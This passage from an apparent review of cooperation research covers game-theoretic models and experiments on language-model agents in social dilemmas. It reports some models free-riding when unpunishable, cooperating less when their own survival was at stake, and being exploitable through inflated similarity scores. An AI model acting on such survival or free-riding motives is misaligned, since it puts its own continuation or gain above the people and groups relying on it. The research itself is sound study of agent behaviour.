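Suppose a share x of a population always cooperates, the rest always defect, and agents meet at random for a single round. With the payoffs in the table, a cooperator earns 2x on average and a defector earns 1 + 2x, so defectors earn one unit more whatever the value of x. If each type grows in proportion to its payoff, a population that starts with 90% cooperators has fewer than 2% after eight generations, and its average payoff falls from 1.9 to about 1.

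Reciprocators can persist when agents meet repeatedly, but unconditional cooperators may undermine them. Let δ be 0.8, so each pair plays five rounds on average. The row player's expected totals are as follows.

| | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against tit-for-tat | Against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Defector | 15 | 7 | 5 |

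Among tit-for-tat players, an unconditional cooperator earns 10, the same as everyone else, so the share of unconditional cooperators can grow by chance. If a few defectors arrive when that share is above 3/8, they earn more than either kind of cooperator. Mistakes make it more likely that the share gets that high, because unconditional cooperators don't respond to a mistake by defecting and so avoid the retaliation that lowers tit-for-tat's payoff.

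The unconditional cooperators then lose the most, because they get nothing from defectors. Once the unconditional cooperators are gone, tit-for-tat can recover if it still makes up more than a quarter of the population. Danielson's reciprocal cooperator avoids this cycle by exploiting unconditional cooperators, which keeps them from spreading.

### When like meets like

Random matching is a harsh assumption, because relatives, neighbours and classmates often share values and deal with each other more than with strangers. Suppose an agent meets its own type with probability σ, the assortativity, and otherwise meets someone at random. In a single round, a cooperator earns 2σ + 2(1 − σ)x and a defector earns 1 + 2(1 − σ)x. The cooperator earns 2σ − 1 more, so cooperators spread when σ is above 1/2.

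That is also the degree of morality, κ, at which *homo moralis* cooperates in the payoff table, and Alger and Weibull explain why the two numbers agree. Consider a population whose members all do x, and a few newcomers who do y. The residents almost always meet each other and earn π(x, x). A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ, so it earns

(1 − σ)π(y, x) + σπ(y, y).

This is the utility function of *homo moralis* with κ equal to σ. Residents with that κ already do whatever would earn a newcomer the most, so a newcomer can at best match their earnings by behaving as they do.

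Alger and Weibull prove that residents who are *homo moralis* with κ = σ can resist any small group of newcomers who would behave differently, if the residents have a single best reply to their own behaviour. They also prove that some newcomer can displace residents of any type that settles on one way of behaving, if that behaviour differs from what *homo moralis* with κ = σ would do. The proof assumes that agents meet in pairs, cannot choose their partners, and know how common each type is but not which type they have met.

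Selection acts on what agents do, so it doesn't always remove selfishness. When σ is below 1/2 in the payoff table, selfish agents and agents with κ = σ both defect, and neither can displace the other. Selfish agents are at a disadvantage when a little morality would change their behaviour. In the joint project with equal costs, effort rises steadily with κ, so even a small σ favours agents who put in somewhat more effort than selfish agents would.

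Alger and Weibull calculate that if children take their values from either parent with equal probability, σ is 1/2 between siblings and 1/4 between half-siblings. Siblings are therefore exactly at the threshold for cooperation in the payoff table. In another example, a teacher's new course on business ethics influences 40 of the 100 students in a class, and half of all graduates form partnerships with classmates. This gives a σ of about 0.2, which is enough to raise effort in the joint project from 0.5 to 0.6 but far below the threshold in the payoff table.

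If people can see a partner's class but not the partner's beliefs, the model predicts that they will treat classmates and outsiders differently. κ would be about 0.39 between two members of the class and zero between people from different classes. The same person could likewise be moral with family and selfish in a market. Selection of this kind therefore offers little support for cooperation with strangers, the partners for whom an agent most needs a rule.

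### When agents can see each other's type

The result changes if agents know what kind of partner they have met. Alger and Weibull note that, under random matching, selection leads to selfishness when preferences are private but usually favours other preferences when partners can see them. One reason, shown in the payoff table, is that Gauthier's constrained maximizers, however rare they are, earn more than straightforward maximizers if they never misjudge a partner, so they spread.

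Rule-followers who cannot recognize each other must treat all partners alike. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2023) cites a proof by Werner Güth and Hartmut Kliemt that conditional cooperators die out when agents are matched at random and their types are hidden. In Wang and Wu's own model, agents can choose their partners. A set of pairs is stable if each pair keeps to an arrangement that neither member would break, and no two agents would both gain by leaving their partners for each other.

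Selfish agents can fail in this setting because they get stuck in arrangements that waste part of what a pair could earn. Agents that care only about the pair's total can also fail, because they accept a small share of it and so earn less than their partners. Two other types do well when agents can see each other's preferences. The first insists on the largest total for the pair and, only once that is secured, seeks the best payoff for itself. It can leave an unfair partner, find another agent of its own type and split the largest total equally. The second gets no satisfaction from dealing with other types, but seeks the largest total when paired with its own.

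When preferences are hidden, only agents that value only their own kind are sure to keep their advantage. An agent of the fairer type hesitates to leave a bad partner, because the next one may be of another type and behave worse. Agents that value only their own kind, which Wang and Wu call parochial, lose nothing by leaving an outsider. A population of them cooperates fully, but each agent avoids anyone who follows a different rule, even if both would earn more together.

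### Kantians who start from the selfish outcome

Some Kantian agents can compete successfully with selfish agents without avoiding them. In Roemer's multiplicative equilibrium, no agent wants everyone's contribution scaled up or down by the same factor. In *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, Sloev and Lianos (2026) find that how well agents who apply this test do against selfish ones depends on the reference point from which contributions are scaled.

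In the joint project with equal costs, a selfish agent puts in 0.5 whatever the other does, and two Kantians each put in 1. A Kantian that meets a selfish agent and scales total effort puts in about 0.81, the level at which it would not want both efforts multiplied by any common factor. If it instead scales only the effort above 0.5, the selfish agent's effort stays the same, because none of it is above 0.5. The Kantian would then be the only one doing more than 0.5, and it does not want that.

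| Type of agent | Meets a Kantian | Meets a selfish agent |
|---|---|---|
| Kantian, scaling total effort | 1 | 0.65 |
| Selfish, where Kantians scale total effort | 1.06 | 0.75 |
| Kantian, scaling effort above 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Selfish, where Kantians scale effort above 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Kantians who scale total effort always earn less than selfish agents with the same partner, so selection removes them. Kantians who start from 0.5 never earn less than selfish agents with the same partner, and they earn more whenever they meet each other. Sloev and Lianos prove this for a class of such games, and they also prove that a population of Kantians who start from 0.5 is evolutionarily stable.

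The better starting point makes the universalizing rule conditional in practice, since the agent makes an extra effort only with a partner that does so too. The result requires a Kantian to see its partner's type, because otherwise it would have to choose its effort before knowing what it was scaling. Sloev and Lianos also assume that two Kantians settle on the better of their two equilibria. In the other, both put in 0.5 and can remain there because neither has any extra effort to scale.

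Two related papers raise doubts about how firm such a rule is. According to *The Scale of Universalization in Multiplicative Kantian Equilibrium* (2026), relabelling the actions without changing the payoffs can alter the Kantian prediction but not the Nash prediction. *Moral Geometry* (2026) shows that a Kantian can choose its scale strategically when a selfish partner sees the choice and adjusts to it. An agent that chooses its scale for its own advantage may do well, but its partners then need to know both the rule and the scale.

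### AI players that help everyone or only cooperators

An AI agent can earn little and still survive if its owner keeps it running for its effect on others. *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma through Discriminatory and Samaritan AIs* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) models AI players in a population of human-like agents that can change strategy. Samaritan AIs help everyone, including defectors, while discriminatory AIs help only cooperators.

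Discriminatory AIs weaken the incentive to defect. Suppose a share *a* of each person's encounters in the payoff table are with AIs. If the AIs are Samaritans, a defector still earns one unit more than a cooperator. If they discriminate, the defector's lead falls to 1 − 2*a*. That lead is half a unit when a quarter of encounters are with AIs, and cooperators earn more than defectors when over half are.

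Zimmaro and colleagues compared Samaritan AIs, which cooperate with everyone, with discriminatory AIs, which defect against defectors. They found that Samaritan AIs can bring about more human cooperation when payoff differences only moderately influence whether people change strategy. Discriminatory AIs did better only when people responded strongly to those differences. This is probably because people who pay little attention to payoffs are influenced more by the examples around them, and Samaritan AIs set an example of cooperation even for defectors.

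In a version where people could tell AIs from humans, cooperation was higher when people ignored how well the AIs performed. A Samaritan AI earns nothing from defectors, so people who compare earnings have little reason to imitate it.

### Agents that learn from moral rewards

In these models, each type's behaviour follows from its preferences. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023), agents instead learn by trial and error which actions earn moral rewards. The study paired six types of agent in every combination. In the formulas below, *m* is the agent's own payoff in a round and *o* is its partner's.

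| Agent | Reward in each round |
|---|---|
| Selfish | *m* |
| Utilitarian | *m* + *o* |
| "Deontological" | −5 for defecting if the partner cooperated in the previous round, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue-equality | 1 − \|*m* − *o*\|/(*m* + *o*) |
| Virtue-kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |
| Virtue-mixed | the average of the equality reward and a kindness reward scaled to a maximum of 1 |

The "deontological" agent's rule is conditional, since the agent loses nothing by defecting on a partner that has just defected. But it gains nothing either, so it has no reason to retaliate. The kindness agent comes closer to cooperating unconditionally.

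Each pair played three games. The prisoner's dilemma used the payoff table with one unit added to every payoff. In the volunteer's dilemma, the worst outcome is that nobody cooperates, so a player whose partner defects does better by cooperating. In the stag hunt, a player whose partner cooperates does better by cooperating too.

| | Both cooperate | Cooperates alone | Defects alone | Both defect |
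|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Stag hunt | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

Each agent saw only the two moves from the previous round. For each combination of moves, it estimated the long-run reward from cooperating and from defecting, and updated those estimates as it played. It chose at random at first, then gradually shifted to the action it rated higher. Each pair of agents played 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated this 100 times.

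In all three games, the utilitarian, "deontological", kindness and mixed agents learned to cooperate with each other in every run. None of them ever exploited a partner. The utilitarian agent maximizes the total payoff, the "deontological" and kindness agents follow norms, and the mixed agent combines a norm with a concern for equality, so agents with different moral aims can cooperate when the same act serves those aims.

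The selfish agent exploited all four in every run of the prisoner's dilemma, and two selfish agents playing each other always ended in mutual defection. The selfish agent was less damaging in the other games, reaching mutual cooperation with the four in over 40% of runs in the volunteer's dilemma and over 55% in the stag hunt.

The equality agent protected itself better and cooperated less. In the prisoner's dilemma, it matched the selfish agent's defection in every run, but two equality agents also ended in mutual defection half the time. An equality agent's reward is 1 whether both agents cooperate or both defect, so the reward doesn't favour mutual cooperation, even though both players score higher that way. The equality agent also exploited the four cooperative types in 15–20% of runs, although this lowered its own reward. Tennant and colleagues traced the exploitation to unfinished learning,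 and it disappeared when they extended training to 50,000 rounds. An agent that mixed equality with kindness resisted exploitation only when equality had more than 80% of the weight, and it then behaved like a pure equality agent.

Against a program that always defected, the "deontological" agent ended up defecting in only half of the runs, because its reward was the same whether it cooperated or defected. Against the selfish learner, it cooperated in every run and lost. A designer who wanted the agent to reciprocate would have to reward retaliation or give some weight to the agent's own payoff.

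The selfish learner is a poor model of a calculating agent. The researchers weighted each round's reward at 0.9 times the previous round's, so steady cooperation with tit-for-tat was worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 and constant defection was worth 4 + 18 = 22. Yet the selfish learner learned to defect against tit-for-tat in every run. It also exploited cooperators in up to 43% of stag hunt runs, even though defecting on a cooperator in that game lowers its payoff from 5 to 4. Its failure to cooperate therefore doesn't show that self-interest rules out cooperation in a long game.

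Training details mattered less for simple norms. When agents made only 5% of their moves at random from the start, the selfish, utilitarian and equality agents settled on different strategies from run to run, but the "deontological" and kindness agents still learned to cooperate with agents of their own type. Following a rule can be easier to learn than achieving an outcome, because the reward depends less on what the partner does.

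But the two norm-based agents were never tempted to defect, because their rewards left out their own payoffs. Raising the payoff for defecting on a cooperator from 4 to 40 would not have changed what they learned. The experiments test whether these rewards lead to compatible behavior, but they cannot show how large a gain would make a rule-follower defect. The agents are also too small to make promises, explain a refusal or ask why a partner defected. Tennant and colleagues describe them as very simplified forms of ethical systems.

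### Choosing partners in a mixed population

An agent with a harmless-looking rule may behave badly once it can choose whom to deal with. In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) put 16 agents into a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. They kept the selfish agent and four of the moral types, leaving out the mixed one, and added a hostile counterpart of each moral type. For example, an anti-utilitarian tries to minimize the joint payoff, and an aggressive agent earns its reward by defecting.

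The researchers compared nine populations, each with eight agents of one type and one of every other type. The mix stayed the same throughout. In each of 30,000 episodes, every agent saw the others' latest moves, picked one of them as a partner and played a round.

With a utilitarian or a kind majority, about 70% of agents were cooperating by the end. Utilitarians took longer to learn to cooperate, while the kind agents went through an unstable period of defection before most players learned to avoid defectors. With a "deontological" majority, only about 60% of agents cooperated, although the majority's own members learned very early to cooperate almost all the time. Cooperation was lowest with an anti-utilitarian majority.

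The "deontological" agents lowered the rate by mostly choosing anti-utilitarian and aggressive partners, which exploited them. Tennant and colleagues explain that this was the safest way to avoid the penalty, which applied only to defecting on a cooperator. Agents still made 5% of their moves at random, so even an agent that had learned to cooperate would sometimes defect. Doing so against a habitual defector broke no rule.

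The "deontological" agents therefore kept their rule by avoiding those it was meant to protect. A kind agent had no reason to avoid them, since it earned the same reward for cooperating with anyone. The problem arises when a narrow constraint is the agent's only guide. A duty to seek out cooperators, or some concern for results, would give the agent a reason to choose better partners.

Changing the majority had a small effect on the selfish agent, which defected most of the time in most populations. Among utilitarians, its cooperation fell to about 10% in the second half of training. It cooperated most, at nearly 40%, when half the population cared about equality. Those agents cooperated only about 40% of the time, and their population reached equal payoffs as often through mutual defection as through mutual cooperation. A majority of kind agents, which the selfish agent could exploit, therefore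 produced more cooperation overall than the equality-focused majority that made it more cooperative.

Across the populations, the "deontological" agents had the lowest payoffs in the game, even though they often scored well on their own moral reward. The experiment let agents learn but never replaced those with low payoffs. If owners had switched to whichever type earned more, the "deontological" agents would probably have been among the first replaced, and the hostile agents that prospered by exploiting them would then have lost their best source of payoffs.

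## What language-model agents do in social dilemmas

Tennant and colleagues specified the moral reward that each of their agents learned to maximize. A language-model agent, which uses a language model to choose its actions, has no such formula to inspect. Its behavior depends on the text it learned from, its developer's further training and the instructions in its prompt. Researchers have to infer from its choices whether it follows a moral rule, calculates payoffs or reacts to the game's wording.

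In a plain one-shot prisoner's dilemma, recent models defect, as a calculating agent would. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026, *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*) gave nine models the payoff table used here and told them to maximize their own points. Eight models from 2025 and 2026 defected essentially every time, which repeats a finding from *CoopEval*. The ninth, OpenAI's GPT-4o from 2024, sometimes cooperated and sometimes defected.

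This result is limited evidence about moral rules. The user told the models to maximize points, so a model that defected did what the user asked, and neither the action labels nor the story mentioned a promise or a victim. The result does suggest that these models have no rule of cooperation strong enough to override such an instruction.

### Telling a model that its partner is similar

Kundu and colleagues then told each model, as a percentage, how similar the other agent's decision-making was to its own. This score described how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions about the same problem. It ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, and each model answered ten times per score. The researchers also told the models that the other agent saw the same information and was independently maximizing its own points.

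A high enough score should lead a superrational agent to cooperate, but the score should make no difference to an agent that cooperates from duty.

Six of the nine models behaved like superrational agents. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B always defected at a score of 0% and always cooperated at 100%, and they reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%. DeepSeek, Kimi and Gemma switched abruptly, while Gemini and Grok changed over several steps. GPT-4o became only slightly more cooperative as the score rose. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores. The cooperation rates are rough because each model gave only ten answers per score.

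To explain the switch, Kundu and colleagues define a similarity equilibrium, in which all players use the same strategy and none would gain by changing it if each of the others made the same change with probability *b* and otherwise kept the original strategy. When *b* is 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and when *b* is 1, it is Roemer's simple Kantian equilibrium.

For the payoffs in the table, the calculation is the same as for Alger and Weibull's *homo moralis*, with the belief *b* replacing the moral weight κ, so the threshold is again 1/2. Cooperation is the only similarity equilibrium when *b* is above 1/2, and defection is the only one when *b* is below it.

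The models' responses to other payoffs support this account. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 1/2, and it barely changed what the models did. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation from 2 to 5, and for defecting on a cooperator from 3 to 6, lowers the threshold to 1/5. With larger benefits like these, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma almost always cooperated once the score reached 10% to 30%. More reasoning also brought Gemini closer to the theory. At its highest reasoning setting, it switched sharply to cooperation at about 50%.

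### The reasons models give

Kundu and colleagues had another model search the written explanations for 17 kinds of reason. The agent's own payoff was an important reason in every condition. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of explanations. The welfare of both players rarely appeared. Written explanations may leave out what actually produced a choice, but these match how the choices changed with the payoffs. Most of these models cooperated because they had calculated that cooperating would earn them more.

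The explanations also help show why two models defected 100% of the time. GPT 5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 both argued that defection is dominant, that an identical reasoner will see this too, and that both players will therefore defect. They settled on defection before considering the similarity between the players. Players who reason identically would also both cooperate if either did.

At 80% similarity, Claude sometimes calculated instead, and found that cooperating was worth 1.6 and defecting 1.4. These figures are correct if the partner makes the opposite choice the other 20% of the time, in which case cooperating is better above 75% similarity. Other explanations were based on the assumption that the partner defects the rest of the time, which lowers the threshold to 50%. "80% similar" could mean either, so some of the differences between models may come from the ambiguous phrase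 rather than from different views about how to decide.

Two other studies from 2026 approach similarity differently. According to Kundu and colleagues, Za, Panos and Cuheln told models whether their partner would reach the same conclusion, and found that cooperation depended on whether models expected their partner to reason as they did, not on whether the partner was the same model. Superrationality, unlike loyalty to one's own kind, predicts this result. Meulemans and co-authors let agents infer similarity from the record of their games with each other, or from how each had played against the same third parties. An agent with that record can also learn how its partner behaves, so it may cooperate for reasons other than similarity.

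### Similarity without evidence

A superrational agent needs good evidence that its partner is similar, and many of the models accepted very poor evidence. Kundu and colleagues told the models that the score came from comparing the two agents' answers to a set of questions, such as expert-level exam questions, moral dilemmas or questions about everyday interests. In two versions, they said it came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses that had nothing to do with either agent.

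The source of the score made little difference, although the instructions encouraged the models to consider its relevance. Gemini and Claude cooperated in response to random scores. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these scores as noise, but when a random score reached 100%, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25% of the time and Gemma about 67%. Gemini, Grok and Qwen had also cooperated when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

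Rewording the same information also changed some models' choices. When told how different the partner was instead of how similar, Gemma cooperated only at 0% different and Claude always defected. Gemini and GPT 5.4 mini hardly changed. "20% different" and "80% similar" mean the same thing, so no calculation about the partner justifies treating them differently.

Cooperation was also weaker with more players. In a three-player game, each player could contribute one unit, which grew to 1.5 units and was then shared equally. A contributor loses half a unit on its own contribution and gains half a unit for each other player that contributes. If each of the others copies it with probability *b*, contributing has a positive expected return when *b* is above 1/2, as in the two-player game. But DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time, and Claude stopped cooperating altogether.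 Only Gemini cooperated at high rates when similarity was 60% or more. Kundu and colleagues note that at 50% similarity there is only a 25% chance that both of the others will follow. That may explain the models' hesitation, but it doesn't justify it, because a single extra contributor also helps.

In a further test, Kundu and colleagues gave pairs of models similarity scores based on their actual answers to a very hard academic exam before they played. When the scores measured how often the two models agreed, they were low, most models defected and the average payoff was 1.02. When each model instead judged its partner's answers and explanations, the scores were much higher and the average payoff was 1.62, although the models were no more alike. Anyone who can inflate such a score can exploit an agent that cooperates because of it.

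### What a moral description changes

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, 2025) added morality, which the similarity study left out, and gave the agents no explicit goal. Its framework, MoralSim, has a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a repeated public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pool. Each game had one neutral description and three moral ones.

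- In contractual reporting, two business partners have signed a contract to report their earnings truthfully and pool them.
- In privacy protection, two rival AI companies can respect their users' privacy or gain an advantage by violating it.
- In green production, two competing manufacturers can choose a safe process or a cheaper one that harms the environment.

Each agent faced one opponent that always cooperated and another that always defected. In some runs, the simulation ended early if the agent's payoff fell too low. The table shows average cooperation, which for the public goods game is the share of its money the agent contributed. The last column shows how closely the agent's moves matched its opponent's previous moves under the moral descriptions.

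| Model | Cooperation, neutral description | Cooperation, moral descriptions | Match with opponent's last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.8% | 76.3% | 52.7% |
| GPT-4o | 20.1% | 68.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0% | 55.8% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.9% | 48.7% | 55.8% |
| o3-mini | 20.1% | 46.9% | 55.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.8% | 30.1% | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.6% | 22.7% | 56.5% |
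| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.7% | 15.3% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.0% | 7.9% | 55.6% |

Every model cooperated more when the description gave it a moral reason to. Backmann and colleagues conclude that no model behaves morally in a consistent way, but their score counts only unconditional cooperation as fully moral. A strict reciprocator would score only a little over 50%, because it would cooperate with the opponent that always cooperates and soon stop cooperating with the one that always defects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 55.8%, but it matched its opponent's last move 76% of the time, while an agent that ignored its opponent would match about half the time. Of the nine models, it comes closest to following a conditional rule. GPT-4o-mini's choices depended much less on its opponent.

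Most models cooperated most under contractual reporting and least under privacy protection. Backmann and colleagues suggest that the players' relationship may explain the difference, since they were business partners in the contract scenario and competitors in the other two. Respect for promises could also explain it, because only the business partners had signed anything. Concern for victims doesn't explain it, because breaking the contract harmed only the other player, while the other two violations harmed outsiders. To isolate the promise's effect, an experimenter would have to describe the same partners with and without a contract.

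The models' cooperation depended more on the situation than on the wording of the prompt. When Backmann and colleagues reworded the prompts for two of the set-ups, cooperation by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 changed by only 1.8 percentage points on average. All nine models cooperated less when their survival was at stake, as one would expect if they give moral considerations a finite weight. They also cooperated less in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, partly because some of them often made partial contributions, which the prisoner's dilemma doesn't allow. The nine models date from 2025 or earlier, so their cooperation rates are weak evidence of how current models behave.

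### Prompting a model to universalize

One earlier experiment gave agents something close to a universalizing rule. In GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Piatti and co-authors, language-model agents drew on a shared resource that regrew over time, such as the fish in a lake. Smaller models often failed to sustain the resource because they took too much, according to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a "universalization" prompt that improved cooperation by telling the agents, for example, that the lake would be empty if everyone fished more than a certain amount.

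A hypothetical lake shows what such a prompt adds. Five agents share 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to 100 tons. If each takes 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills. If one agent takes 12 while the others take 10, the lake recovers to 96 tons. If all five take 12 every month, it recovers to 80 tons, then to 40, and the third month's catch empties it. An agent that calculates the effect of its own extra catch finds a loss of only 4 tons. It has to calculate what would happen if everyone did the same to find that the fish would run out.

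The prompt tells the agent what would happen if everyone acted the same way, but not why that should matter. An agent might fish less because it accepts a duty to act as everyone should. It might also have missed the danger of overfishing until the prompt pointed it out, or expect the others to read the same warning and fish less too. Better cooperation after the prompt fits all three explanations. If a warning about the total catch worked just as well without mentioning what "everyone" does, the agents would have been responding to information rather than a rule.

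Later work has mostly extended GovSim in other ways. Backmann and colleagues adapted it for MoralSim. Gupta and colleagues removed both the universalization prompt and the explicit description of payoffs, so their agents had to learn the effects of overuse from experience. The agents could punish each other, learn from more successful agents and vote on a norm for the group. The models still differed systematically in how well they sustained cooperation.

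### Models trained to reason

Training a model to reason at length before it answers might help it see the value of cooperating, or see how to profit when others cooperate. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compared such models with conventional ones in a 15-round public goods game played by seven copies of the same model. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, only one of which allowed members to reward and punish each other. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and split the total equally among its members, so if all seven agents joined the same group, a contributor got back only about 0.23 of each token it gave. The researchers called agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer free-riders.

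| Model | Average contribution | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

The four conventional models at the top never began free-riding, while o1-mini's cooperation collapsed over time. In one explanation, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff in a group that could not punish it, although nobody had told the agents to maximize anything.

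The table supports a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper's title. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, so something else in their training may have made them less cooperative. And o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, though the highest figure comes from a single run. MoralSim provides some further evidence that reasoning reduces cooperation, because DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, cooperated less than DeepSeek-V3 from the same company. In Kundu and colleagues' study, however, more reasoning made Gemini switch more sharply between defection and cooperation at the point where cooperation became advantageous. Reasoning may therefore make models follow incentives more closely, which would reduce cooperation in games that reward defection.

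The conventional models' contributions are not good evidence that they follow a moral rule either. On three of the four models, nearly all the agents joined the group with rewards and punishments, where contributing can serve an agent's own interest. A typical explanation from Llama was that contributing everything would increase its own payoff and might bring it rewards from the others. Cooperative arguments were much more common among the models whose cooperation grew, but explanations often combined self-interest with concern for the group.

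### Contributing when nothing is at risk

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found a better test for rule-following, which is whether a model contributes when doing so can't benefit anyone. In their game, six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ends with less than 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's remaining units with a known probability. A fair share is 20 units per player, or 2 per round. Unlike in a true social dilemma, a player can gain by contributing if its contribution decides whether the group reaches the target.

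Reaching the target is better for the group only when the risk is above 50%. If every player pays a fair share, each keeps 20 units. If nobody pays, each keeps 36 units on average when the risk is 10%, but only 4 when it is 90%. In an earlier experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of the games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

Four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested paid about a fair share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and any contribution was lost. The researchers then replaced normative wording, such as the statement that the group "must" reach the target, with neutral wording. In a further version, they told the models that only their own final cash payoff mattered. Average contributions were as follows:

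| Model | No risk, original wording | No risk, neutral wording | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

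Models that paid at zero risk acted like the people who waited at a red light that protected nobody. Self-interest, altruism and fear of risk can't explain this. The normative words don't explain it either, since most models kept paying without them. But Claude and Gemini almost stopped paying when given a selfish goal, so if they had a rule of paying their share, the goal largely overrode it.

Huynh and colleagues call this behaviour a default but don't claim to know what produces it. One possibility they raise is that an equal split is the most obvious answer, which a model can work out from the target without a hint. A model that divides 120 by six players and ten rounds will contribute 2 per round whether or not it has any sense of fairness. When the researchers asked separately which strategy earned more, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly at both low and high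 risk, but their contributions stayed almost the same. A strongly risk-averse player might also keep contributing at low risk, though not at zero risk.

Some models follow the default only conditionally. When their five scripted partners never paid, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost entirely stopped paying once the target was out of reach, while Qwen and Grok paid another 11 or 12 units. But no model consistently calculated its best choice. The models played in the way that earned them most in only 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners, and in all 186 the best choice happened to be the fair share.

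Qwen agents usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, so groups of six reached the target in only 2% of games. This pattern fits neither a sense of duty nor concern for their own payoff, since both would favor contributing in the last round. An agent that has contributed 18 units has 22 left. At 90% risk, it keeps 20 units for certain if it contributes 2 more and that completes the target, but only 2.2 on average if it withholds them.

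One such agent can cause a group of otherwise dependable agents to fail. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Gemini agents contribute exactly their share, so the group falls short if a single contribution is missing. Groups of Claude agents, which tend to contribute slightly more than their share, could make up for a missing contribution.

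### Which models people would copy

Users who compare results may switch to whichever agent earns most. Huynh and colleagues modelled this by letting agents copy others with higher payoffs. When the whole population was a single group of six, Qwen spread most because it contributed least. At 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for groups of randomly chosen models. In a population of 30 that formed new groups of six at random, Gemini spread most at moderate and high risk because its fair-share groups did well.

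A larger population doesn't help cooperation if the groups within it are large. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, instructed three models to write either collective or selfish strategies for social dilemmas. They then simulated 512 users who could copy the model and instruction of someone who earned more. In larger groups, most users ended up with selfish agents and everyone earned little. In this study, the user's instruction determined whether an agent was meant to cooperate, and the model only wrote the strategy for carrying it out.

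### Similar rates from different rules

Even when agents cooperate at a human-like rate, we can infer little from that rate about the rule they follow. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026), in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, used language-model agents to repeat a large experiment in which people played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours in a network. From nine models, the researchers chose the one whose overall cooperation rate was closest to the human players'. Cooperation among its agents fell over the early rounds and then stabilised, as it had among people.

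But the agents varied much less than people did. In one network, people cooperated in 37% of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across individuals, while the agents averaged 29%, with a standard deviation of 7. The agents also responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random brought some of the statistics closer to those for people, but it didn't correct how the remaining agents made decisions.

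None of these experiments identifies a model that follows a cooperative rule despite both temptation and a contrary instruction. Models do respond to moral facts, such as a signed contract, but they can cooperate much less when a researcher gives them a selfish goal or puts their survival at risk. A more direct test would keep the contract in place and vary the other conditions, for example by raising the gain from breaking it tenfold, telling some agents to maximize profit, and pairing them with partners that keep or break their own side. An agent that honoured the contract under all these conditions, and defected only when there was no contract, would be following a rule of keeping its agreements.

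## Giving AI agents rules or changing the game

Language models cooperate unevenly, so a designer who wants agents with different owners to cooperate reliably has to change the agents or the game. The designer can train the agents to follow a moral rule, so that they refuse to defect even when defecting benefits them, or add a cooperation mechanism to the game that removes the benefit.

### Training a rule into a language model

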